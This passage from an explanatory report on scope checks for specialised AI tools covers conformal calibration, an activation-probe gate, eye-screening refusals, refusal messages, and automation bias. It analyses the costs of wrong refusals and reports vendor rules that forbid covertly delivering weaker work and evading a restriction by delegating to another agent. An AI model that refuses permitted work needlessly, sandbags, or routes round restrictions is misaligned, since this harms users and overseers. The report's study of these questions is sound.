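The tool then refuses any request that scores higher than the 970th smallest score.

This works because a new in-scope request, if it comes from the same source as the others, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions once added to the list. The tool refuses it only if it lands in the top 30, which has a probability of 3 percent. This holds whatever the score measures and however its values are distributed.

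The 3 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 999 examples, the true rate for any one cut-off will usually be between about 2 and 4 percent. The 3 percent is also an average over users. If 90 percent of requests come from a group with a 2 percent refusal rate, the other 10 percent could face a 12 percent rate and the overall rate would still be within the limit.

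The limit on wrong refusals holds only if future in-scope requests resemble the calibration set. Suppose the developer calibrates the contract reviewer on clean files from a public database, and a customer then uploads scans with handwritten changes. The scans may be within the written scope but still get much higher scores, so the tool could refuse far more than 3 percent of them.

Conformal calibration does not limit missed requests, because it uses no out-of-scope examples. If out-of-scope requests get the same range of scores as in-scope ones, the tool will refuse 3 percent of them and answer the rest. The developer has to measure missed requests separately.

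### The SCOPE gate

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal calibration with a probe on a language model's activations. The researchers train the probe on in-scope requests and a sample of out-of-scope ones, try it at each layer of the model, and keep the layer where it best separates the two groups. They then set the cut-off using in-scope requests alone, with a 5 percent limit on wrong refusals. The tool can run this check before generating an answer, and the check adds only about 1.5 percent to the time the model takes to process a request.

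The researchers tested the gate on several kinds of boundary and compared it with other scores, including Mahalanobis distance at the same layer. The table shows the share of requests refused with each method, averaged over five runs.

| In-scope requests | Requests tested | Refused by the SCOPE gate | Refused by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Unrelated text from a translation dataset | 100% | 100% |
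| Travel questions | Banking questions | 94% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a different task | 40% | 0% |
| Bank questions on 38 topics | Bank questions on 39 other topics | 4% | 18% |
| Bank questions on 38 topics | In-scope questions, reworded | 13% | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% |

The gate worked very well when out-of-scope requests concerned a different subject. It failed on near-miss requests, refusing only 4 percent of them compared with 6 percent of ordinary in-scope film reviews. Mahalanobis distance caught a few more near misses, but it also refused every in-scope question that another model had reworded. The 5 percent limit did not hold for those questions because they no longer resembled the calibration set.

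A separate comparison in the paper, using Llama 2 (7B) on the same bank questions, gives much better figures. The gate caught 94 percent of the out-of-scope questions and had an AUC of 0.96, while highest class probability (AUC 0.47) and energy (AUC 0.42) did worse than random guessing. The gap between 94 and 4 percent is probably because the probe was trained on similar out-of-scope questions in one test but not in the other. If so, a developer can get good results on the near misses it collects in advance, but should expect poor results on the rest.

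In that comparison, wrong refusals ranged from 1.1 to 8.6 percent across five sets of in-scope requests, against the limit of 5 percent. The seven models in the study are small and no longer current. Larger models in one family generally separated the two groups better, so a developer with access to a stronger model's activations may get better results.

Li, Wang and colleagues also built an alarm that monitors a stream of requests as a whole. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and it multiplies the score by about 6 after each refusal and by about 0.74 after each acceptance. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. Three refusals at the start of a stream are enough to set it off, and over a long stream it tends to sound if the gate refuses more than about 15 percent of requests. If the gate refuses in-scope requests at its expected rate, the alarm has at most a 1 percent chance of ever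 sounding.

An alarm that monitors a stream of requests can reveal a problem that decisions on single requests miss. Mahalanobis distance caught only 18 percent of the near-miss bank questions, but the alarm sounded in 76 percent of the streams of these questions. A bank could use it to detect that a new branch is sending out-of-scope questions. The bank would still have to read the requests to confirm this, because the alarm also sounded every time for the reworded in-scope questions.

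### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

The burden of a referral is easy to underestimate because much of it falls on people outside the company that sets the cut-off. A well-known example is a Google system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Over eight months, Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics in Thailand to observe and interview nurses who used the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

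Thailand had good reason to try Google's system. It had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and usually emailed the pictures to specialists in batches covering several weeks. Specialists typically replied within one to two weeks of receiving a batch, and MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) puts the whole process at up to 10 weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

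To protect its accuracy, the system rejected photographs below a set quality, which made up more than a fifth of the total. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some of their pictures had blurs or dark areas, which an experienced clinician can often allow for.

Under the original study protocol, a refusal meant an automatic referral to an eye specialist at another clinic on another day, so patients had to take time off work and find transport. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that most Thais with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures and were frustrated when they believed a refused picture showed a healthy eye.

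The nurses may have been wrong about some of these pictures, since most told the researchers that they could spot disease but not judge how severe it was. Slow uploads also added to the delays caused by refusals. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* notes that each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

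*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* cites the study as a case in which an AI tool reduced the quality of care. The evidence doesn't establish this, because interviews and observation can show how refusals burdened patients and staff, but not whether the system found more or less disease than the old process.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that measured accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. Among the 7,651 patients analysed, the system detected 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 percent for the specialists who checked its work, and was about as good as they were at clearing healthy patients. The system referred 31.5 percent of patients, for disease, poor eyesight or unreadable pictures.

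Google's researchers also changed what happened after a refusal. Eye specialists began to review the refused pictures alongside the patient's medical records, instead of seeing every such patient in person (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In terms of Chow's rule, this reduces the burden of a referral on patients, so the system can keep a strict cut-off with less harm to them. The reviews still take up specialists' time, which was in short supply in Thailand.

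The refusal rate has hardly changed, at least in India, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's decisions on 4,537 photographs with those of eye doctors. The system rejected 947 (20.9 percent) as unreadable, and the doctors rejected 596 (13.1 percent). The doctors could therefore read at least 351 of the photographs the system rejected, so by their standard at least 37 percent of its refusals were wrong.

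The system refused 32.5 percent of pictures from people over 60 and 14.9 percent from younger people, a difference that a single refusal rate for all patients would hide. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older eyes are more often cloudy and their pupils may not open as wide.

Indian clinics try to avoid a referral by taking up to three photographs of each eye and, if none is readable, using drops to widen the pupil. If the pictures remain unreadable, they refer the patient. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* describes another eye-screening tool, which is designed to prompt the operator to retake a poor picture on the spot.

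On the pictures it accepted, the Indian system detected 97 percent of severe cases and graded the rest as moderate, so it referred all of them. Part of this accuracy comes from its strict cut-off for picture quality, which its developers chose to favour accurate diagnosis. Brant and colleagues say that each institution could in principle have its own cut-off. A city hospital with eye doctors on site could keep the strict setting, because a referral there is little trouble for the patient. A rural clinic might accept slightly worse pictures, but only after someone has measured how much disease the system misses on them.

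The choice will soon affect many more people. In 2024, Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. In November 2026, the Thai news site Sanook (2026) published a press notice in which the health ministry and the drug company Bayer promoted AI eye screening for 4 million people. If a system refused a fifth of those patients, 800,000 people would need another examination or a specialist to review their pictures.

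## What the tool should say and do with an out-of-scope request

After a scope check stops a request, the user still has a contract to sign or a patient to treat. The tool's next message determines whether the user finds help elsewhere, gives up, or mistakes the refusal for a result.

### Six possible responses

Declining is appropriate when no part of a request is in scope and a wrong answer could do real damage, such as when a user asks whether a court would enforce an exclusivity clause. The user loses whatever help the tool could have given. Declining without explanation can also mislead a lawyer, who may see an empty results page and conclude that the contract contains no such clause.

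If only part of a request is in scope, the tool can answer that part. For the software licence in the earlier example, it would highlight the cap on liability and state that it did not look for an indemnity. Liu and colleagues found that language models handle such mixed requests badly, so ordinary software should split the request before it reaches the model. Some requests should not be split. Highlighting the non-compete clause in the Munich employment contract is of little use to an employer who doesn't know that the clause generally needs a promise of compensation.

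Asking a question works when one missing fact decides whether the request is in scope, such as which country's law governs the contract. It takes the user a few seconds. It fails when users guess or learn which answer gets the tool to proceed. Models also don't reliably ask before they answer, so a fixed form is safer than relying on the model to ask.

The tool can also answer and flag the answer as unvalidated. This is reasonable if a mistake would do little harm and the user can check the answer, as when a lawyer wants a rough summary of a lease before a meeting. The flag has to be specific ("not tested on leases"), because a general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to in-scope answers. Flags get lost when someone copies the answer into an email, and users may ignore them.

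Referring the case to a person is usually the safest response and the most expensive. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the scope check stopped 648. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take a specialist 162 hours, nearly half of it spent on requests the tool could have handled. If the deployer hasn't hired anyone to do this work, users who are referred will wait and still get no help.

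Scoring tools can also withhold the score. The software then has to treat "no score" as a separate result. If a credit tool, for example, stores a missing score as 0, the applicant falls below every lender's minimum, and if the tool stores it as 9999, the applicant passes them all.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government has tested several of these responses on real users of GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant that searches the government's website and answers questions about public services from what it finds. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas.

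The assistant is designed to decline questions that government guidance doesn't cover. In the first pilot, it also failed to answer some questions that the guidance did cover, because users had phrased them ambiguously. The team then let it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88 percent of in-scope questions. The post gives no estimate of how much the clarifying questions contributed to this result.

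The assistant's answers are 90 percent accurate by the team's strict standard. If that figure applies to the questions it answers, then out of 1,000 in-scope questions, 120 get no answer, 88 get an answer with something wrong or missing, and 792 get a fully accurate one. Many of the 88 would be partial answers, since the team says that "inaccurate" often means the assistant answered only part of the question. The post doesn't report how often the assistant answered out-of-scope questions, although *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the correct handling of such questions among the team's evaluation criteria.

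Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. As of March 2026, the assistant could not transfer them to one, though the team was working on it. Better answers would not have helped these users, because the website's guidance doesn't contain their records.

### Choosing a response

The developer can't use Chow's rule to choose between these responses, because there is no reliable estimate of how likely the tool is to answer an out-of-scope request correctly. The developer can usually base the choice instead on how much harm a wrong answer could do, whether someone could undo that harm in time, and whether qualified help is available.

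| Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Is help at hand? | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Answer with a flag | A lawyer wants a rough summary of a lease |
| Low | Yes | No | Answer with a flag and a way to check | A shop owner asks what "force majeure" means |
| Low | No | Either | Prepare a draft and leave the last step to the user | A manager wants to email the other side about a typing error |
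| High | Yes | Yes | Give no output and refer | A loan applicant's credit file is too old to score |
| High | Yes | No | Answer any separable in-scope part, decline the rest, and advise the user to wait | A small firm without a lawyer has not yet signed a German employment contract |
| High | No | Yes | Give no output and alert a person at once | A 15-year-old on an adult ward may have sepsis |
| High | No | No | Show fixed safety steps that experts have checked | A bystander is alone with someone who has collapsed |

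A request can move between rows. The German contract is reversible until the firm signs it, so the tool should ask about the signing date. The developer also has to fill in the "help" column from facts about the deployment, such as whether a hospital has a paediatrician on duty at night, because a model can't determine these itself.

### What a good refusal contains

When a tool refuses a request, it should tell the user what it did not do, why, and what to do next. It should also avoid showing a partial result that looks complete.

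| Case | Bad message | Good message |
|---|---|---|
| Contract review: the user asked for the liability cap and the indemnity | "Review complete. 1 clause found." | "This tool did not look for an indemnity, because nobody has tested it on those clauses. The contract may still contain one. Section 9 caps liability. Please read the contract for an indemnity or send it to the commercial team." |
| Sepsis alert: the patient is 15 | "Sepsis: no alert." | "No sepsis score. We have tested this model only on patients aged 18 or over. A missing score does not mean low risk. Use the children's early-warning chart and call the paediatric team if you are worried." |
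| Credit: the applicant's file is too old to score | "Declined: you did not reach our minimum score." | "We have not made a decision yet. The credit bureau could not calculate a score, because no lender has reported on your accounts in the past six months. A loan officer will review your application. Please upload 12 months of bank statements by 18 January." |

All three bad messages are dangerous because they are short and look normal. "1 clause found" is true, but most readers would assume the tool searched for both.

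The tool should state any limit at the start of its reply. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested GOV.UK Chat on tax questions, one answer opened with a line that read like a definitive answer and only later advised users to check whether their income was over a threshold. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* warns that someone who reads only the opening line could reach the wrong conclusion.

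The tool should give the real reason for declining a request. If it says "the document is unreadable" when the real reason is "not tested on leases", the user may upload a better scan, which won't help. A message for the public can be less technical than one for staff, but it should lead to the same next step.

Exported results also have to include the refusal. If a lawyer exports the contract review to a spreadsheet, the indemnity cell should contain "not checked", because a colleague who opens the file later will probably read a blank cell as "none".

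### When there is no credit score

A missing credit score shows only that a person's file doesn't meet the minimum requirements for a score, while a low score is evidence about how the person has repaid debts. A lender that rejects everyone without a score would turn away FICO's "credit retired" group, most of whom repaid their debts reliably.

US law requires lenders to explain a rejection but does not generally require them to lend to people without a score. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, the applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons. Telling the applicant only that they did not reach a qualifying score is insufficient under the regulation, so the bad message in the table would not comply. The regulation's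 sample form lists "No credit file" as a reason, so a lender may be able to reject someone on that ground if it is the true reason.

The main argument for manual review is therefore that automatic rejection turns away good applicants. Regulation B gives them some help. If a lender considers credit history, an applicant can ask it to consider other information showing that the history doesn't reflect their creditworthiness. A lender that needs more information can also send a notice of incompleteness, which lists what is missing and sets a reasonable deadline. Both rules are hard to follow if the software has already turned "no score" into "declined".

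Lenders should also take care because most of the credit-retired group are older people, and the Act prohibits age discrimination. Whether a rule against unscored applicants breaks the law would depend on the details, but a lender should know whom its rule excludes before adopting it.

When a lender rejects someone because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an additional notice that names the credit bureau and explains the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. If the lender used a score, the notice must include the score and the main factors behind it. An unscored applicant doesn't get these factors, so the lender's own explanation matters more.

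Manual review fails if the loan officer only looks at the same thin file. The officer needs both different evidence (such as bank statements, income or rent payments) and written criteria for judging it, so that the lender doesn't replace a tested score with one person's impression.

### Emergencies

The argument for answering an out-of-scope emergency question is that waiting may be worse than a mediocre answer. The earlier threshold of 96 percent assumed that a referral would do little harm. If the delay would do 80 percent as much harm as a wrong answer, Chow's rule lowers the confidence needed to answer to 1 − 0.8, or 20 percent. A bystander with no other source of help might reasonably accept advice that a hospital would not.

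The argument against answering is that nobody knows whether an out-of-scope answer meets even the lower threshold. Bad advice can also delay good care. The health app that suggested jet lag to a user with a possible blood clot might have persuaded that person not to call a doctor. And people can usually get help without the tool. Emergency call handlers, for example, can talk a caller through CPR.

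The argument against generated advice seems stronger where the user can phone for help, but the tool can still show a fixed message that clinicians have checked, directing the user to emergency services and giving a few first steps. The tool should show this message before asking any clarifying questions. Reading an unnecessary message takes only a few seconds, so the developer can set the emergency detector to trigger easily, though not so easily that users stop reading the message.

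The case for fuller advice is much stronger on a ship or a remote farm, where help may be hours away. A developer who expects such users should test that advice for them in advance and bring it into scope.

Hospital clinicians who have come to rely on sepsis alerts may be reassured when no alert appears. A patient without a score therefore needs a visible mark on the ward's list, so that staff know the software isn't monitoring that patient.

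Tools outside medicine will also receive emergency messages. Someone who has just been refused a loan might tell the lender's chatbot that they want to die. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. Because 20 to 35 percent of the earlier failures remained, the lender should add a crisis line, in fixed wording, to the model's own reply.

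### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for narrowed tools

Many specialised tools run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each company publishes a document on how its models should behave, including when a developer has limited them to certain tasks.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new text with the previous one, describes five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override the top level, "Root". The other levels, in descending order, are "System" (rules that only OpenAI can change), "Developer", "User" and "Guideline". A developer's instruction to review only commercial contracts therefore outranks a user's request for tax advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" from earlier versions.

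In an example from the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a developer sets up a model as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. In the approved reply, the model says its expertise is cooking and offers to find a recipe. The developer never prohibited sports, but OpenAI treats the question as contrary to the spirit of the instructions. The model doesn't state outright that it won't help with sports, or suggest where else to look. These omissions hardly matter for sports news but would matter for a patient asking about a drug.

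The same version tells models to say clearly when they can't carry out an instruction and then follow the rest, which is the right approach for the cap and the indemnity. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

In one example from the October 2026 version, a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, placing the order immediately and flatly refusing both count as violations, and the approved reply asks whether the user means to make an exception. Mowshowitz notes another addition, that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the task. A contract-review tool that may not give tax advice should therefore not get it from another AI agent and pass it on.

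The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets more explicit minimum protections for users. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, often without giving a reason. Whatever the restrictions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information. It may also decline part of a task, but it should not deliver a deliberately weaker result while pretending it is its best work.

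In its 2025 text, OpenAI commits to providing easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision left this group of principles unchanged. A developer using an OpenAI model should therefore write the emergency message into the tool.

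The companies also differ on requests that the developer's instructions don't mention. Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards helping, within the spirit of the instructions. For example, Claude would normally answer a general coding question put to a software company's support tool. This makes sense for customer service but is risky for a tool with a validated scope, because requests just outside that scope are the most likely to seem within the spirit of the instructions. If the system prompt is only "You review commercial contracts", Claude might reasonably help with an employment contract, so the developer has to list the exclusions.

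Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Those models are now old, but the developer of a contract-review tool should still test the finished tool's refusals.

### What tests of legal tools show

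A tool that often declines may still be inaccurate when it answers. Evidence for this comes from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, which put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and GPT-4. The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused or gave no proper source.

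| Tool (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% | nearly half |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on as few questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave so few complete answers. Its complete answers were wrong about as often as GPT-4's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the tool searched a narrower collection of practical guides, which didn't cover many of the questions. But a tool with a good scope check would have declined those questions and done well on the rest.

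These products have since changed a great deal and have done better in newer tests. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three legal research tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 US legal questions. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised tools, though its sources were weaker.

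A tool's skill at one contract task is poor evidence of its skill at another. In an earlier Vals AI test, from February 2025, the legal assistant Harvey scored 94.8 percent on answering questions about documents but only 65 percent on redlining (marking up changes to a contract), compared with 79.7 percent for lawyers. A law firm that had seen only the first result might well have trusted Harvey with redlining.

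Specialised tools may be better than general chatbots at warning users. In *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting* (2025), the research group Legalbenchmarks.ai gave drafting tasks to lawyers, legal AI tools and general chatbots. On tasks with a high legal risk, the legal tools included explicit risk warnings in 83 percent of their drafts and the chatbots in 55 percent, while the lawyers included none. These warnings were about the contract, not the tool's own limits, so they don't show that a tool would recognise an out-of-scope request.

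### When refusals send users to a general chatbot

Delegates at the MHRA workshop acknowledged that users who are refused can ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. If many do, a strict tool may look safe in its records while its users get unvalidated answers elsewhere.

Whether this makes refusing a mistake depends on how good each answer would be. Let q be the share of refused users who go to a chatbot and act on its answer, while the rest accept a referral costing R. If the chatbot is wrong with probability c, the tool with probability t, and an error costs E, then

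cost of answering = tE

cost of refusing = qcE + (1 − q)R

The table uses the earlier costs of £5,000 per error and £200 per referral, and assumes that half the refused users leave.

| Tool wrong | Chatbot wrong | Cost of answering | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | £2,000 | £600 |
| 20% | 20% | £1,000 | £600 |
| 10% | 20% | £500 | £600 |

When the tool and the chatbot are equally reliable, refusing is still better, because some users get proper help and the others are no worse off. The benefit shrinks as more users turn to the chatbot, but it doesn't reverse. Refusing becomes the worse choice only when the tool would have been clearly better than the chatbot. In the last row, refusing is worse once more than 37.5 percent of refused users turn to the chatbot.

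The objection is therefore strongest against wrong refusals, because the tool has an advantage on in-scope requests. The GOV.UK team reports that its assistant scores higher than widely used consumer chatbots on questions about government. The assistant leaves 12 percent of in-scope questions unanswered, and each one may send someone to a less accurate source. For a contract under foreign law, a strong general model may be as good as the specialised tool or better.

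The calculation leaves out confidentiality. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a personal chatbot account may breach a professional duty, and the firm will have no record of the answer. A firm can reduce this risk by providing an approved general assistant and having the contract reviewer link to it and state clearly that nobody has validated the assistant for the task. This referral costs much less than a lawyer's time.

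OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. That may be true of recipe apps, but patients don't choose the hospital's sepsis model and loan applicants don't choose the lender's software, so neither can punish a badly designed refusal by switching to another tool.

The value of q is the hardest to find, because the tool has no record of what users do when they go elsewhere. A deployer can ask a sample of refused users a week later what they did next. If many took the same kind of request to a chatbot, that kind of request is a good candidate for the developer's next round of validation.

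## Why users trust a tool beyond its validated uses, and what reduces it

No scope check catches every out-of-scope request, so users will sometimes have to decide whether to act on an unvalidated answer. Over-trust means relying on such an answer more than the evidence for that use of the tool warrants.

Few experiments test over-trust outside a tool's scope. These experiments move people from one task or question to another and measure how much trust they carry over. Most experiments on over-trust give people wrong advice on a task the tool is supposed to handle, which shows how people react to a wrong answer that looks normal, but not whether they would notice that their request was out of scope.

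### Trust carries over from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the closest test of out-of-scope use. The researchers gave 240 US adults the same AI assistant for three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and task order varied. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

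Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Some people may be optimistic about AI throughout, which would also produce this pattern. But in an analysis that left out participants' earlier estimates, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted the next starting estimate, so at least some of the trust probably came from what people had just seen.

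Carrying over some trust is not foolish, since a company that builds one good feature may well have built others. The trouble is that people are slow to correct a wrong estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the ideal change after each answer in this experiment as

change = (f − m) / (n + t)

Here f is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the current estimate, n is the number of past answers the person's starting belief counts as, and t is the number of answers seen so far. Someone who starts at 80 percent with n = 9 should lower the estimate by 8 points if the first answer is wrong. Participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the formula prescribes, so this person would typically lower it by about 4 points. This happened even though, unlike most users, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right.

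An experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation is fairly accurate when applied to people. For example, a lawyer who is good at supply agreements can probably make sense of a lease. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) call it a "fallacy of composition" when users apply it to AI. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans, which users may assume can also recognise rarer diseases. They argue this without an experiment of their own.

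Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge an AI by what is hard for humans. They used maths questions on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people find them, but participants still expected it to do better on the ones people find easy. Depending on the question, this led them to use the AI too much or too little, and the error could persist after they had seen many of its answers. Similarly, a lawyer who sees a contract-review tool find an obscure assignment clause may assume it would never miss an easy one.

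In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a small model to predict these revisions and used it to calculate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models.

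The results depended on how sure a user needed to be before relying on an answer. For users who needed only 50 percent confidence, expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for the weakest match. For users who needed 99 percent, GPT-4 had the worst match, apparently because people became overconfident about the most capable model. The evidence for this is weak, because the judgements were simulated and GPT-4's score of 0.379 was close to the best score of 0.392. The models are also old, and today's are less likely to fail at the simple arithmetic that some of them got wrong.

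A more capable tool can leave its users with more wrong answers if its failures are harder to notice. Suppose one contract-review tool finds clauses with 95 percent accuracy but produces gibberish when asked whether a court would enforce them. Lawyers soon learn to ask it only about finding clauses, and it makes 4 errors on 80 questions. A second tool finds clauses equally well and also gives fluent opinions on enforceability, 60 percent of them right. Lawyers ask it the same 80 questions and 20 more about enforceability, and it makes 12 errors, three times as many as the first.

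People vary their trust between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used one general-purpose AI agent for five tasks. Their average trust rating was about 3.9 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks but 3.1 for drafting emails, where they also had by far the strongest wish to approve the agent's actions. However, the students seem to have been reacting to a visible risk, that the agent would do something they could not undo. Users have no such warning when they give a tool validated for supply agreements a lease that looks much like one.

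### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The best-known estimate in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating for each from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

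| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in real screening, because the AI was simulated, its 30 percent error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment also tested wrong advice within the product's supposed scope.

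The effect also occurs with human advice. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

Users can also be misled when a tool flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that contract-review tools should use "no clause found" carefully, because the message may discourage a lawyer from looking.

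Some evidence also comes from everyday care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of heart traces that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a model's advice. One group received unmodified advice. The other received advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and reasoned less accurately.

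*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a more realistic simulation, in which 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A computer decided at random whether the doctor could see an AI assistant's suggestions. Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62 percent without it.

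When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestions, which were still generated in the background, gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 percent of the time. Automation bias therefore doesn't explain all of the matching errors, because some cases mislead both doctors and software. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The paper lists the tool's maker among its affiliations, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

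In a larger simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, Liu, Han and colleagues (*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 2026) found that correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign of the problem. The researchers tested whether software could distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the software probably could not detect a doctor occasionally following a wrong suggestion.

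### Why people stop checking

It often makes sense to stop checking a tool's output. Suppose a lawyer has checked 200 of the contract reviewer's clause searches on supply agreements and found no mistakes. By the formula used earlier for the 102 test contracts, the error rate is probably below 1.5 percent. If an error costs £5,000, skipping a check costs at most about £75 on average, so she is right to stop if each check takes £100 of her time.

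She then uploads a lease. If the tool is wrong about leases 40 percent of the time, skipping the check costs £2,000 on average. But the screen looks the same as before, and her 200 checks give no evidence of how accurate the tool is on leases.

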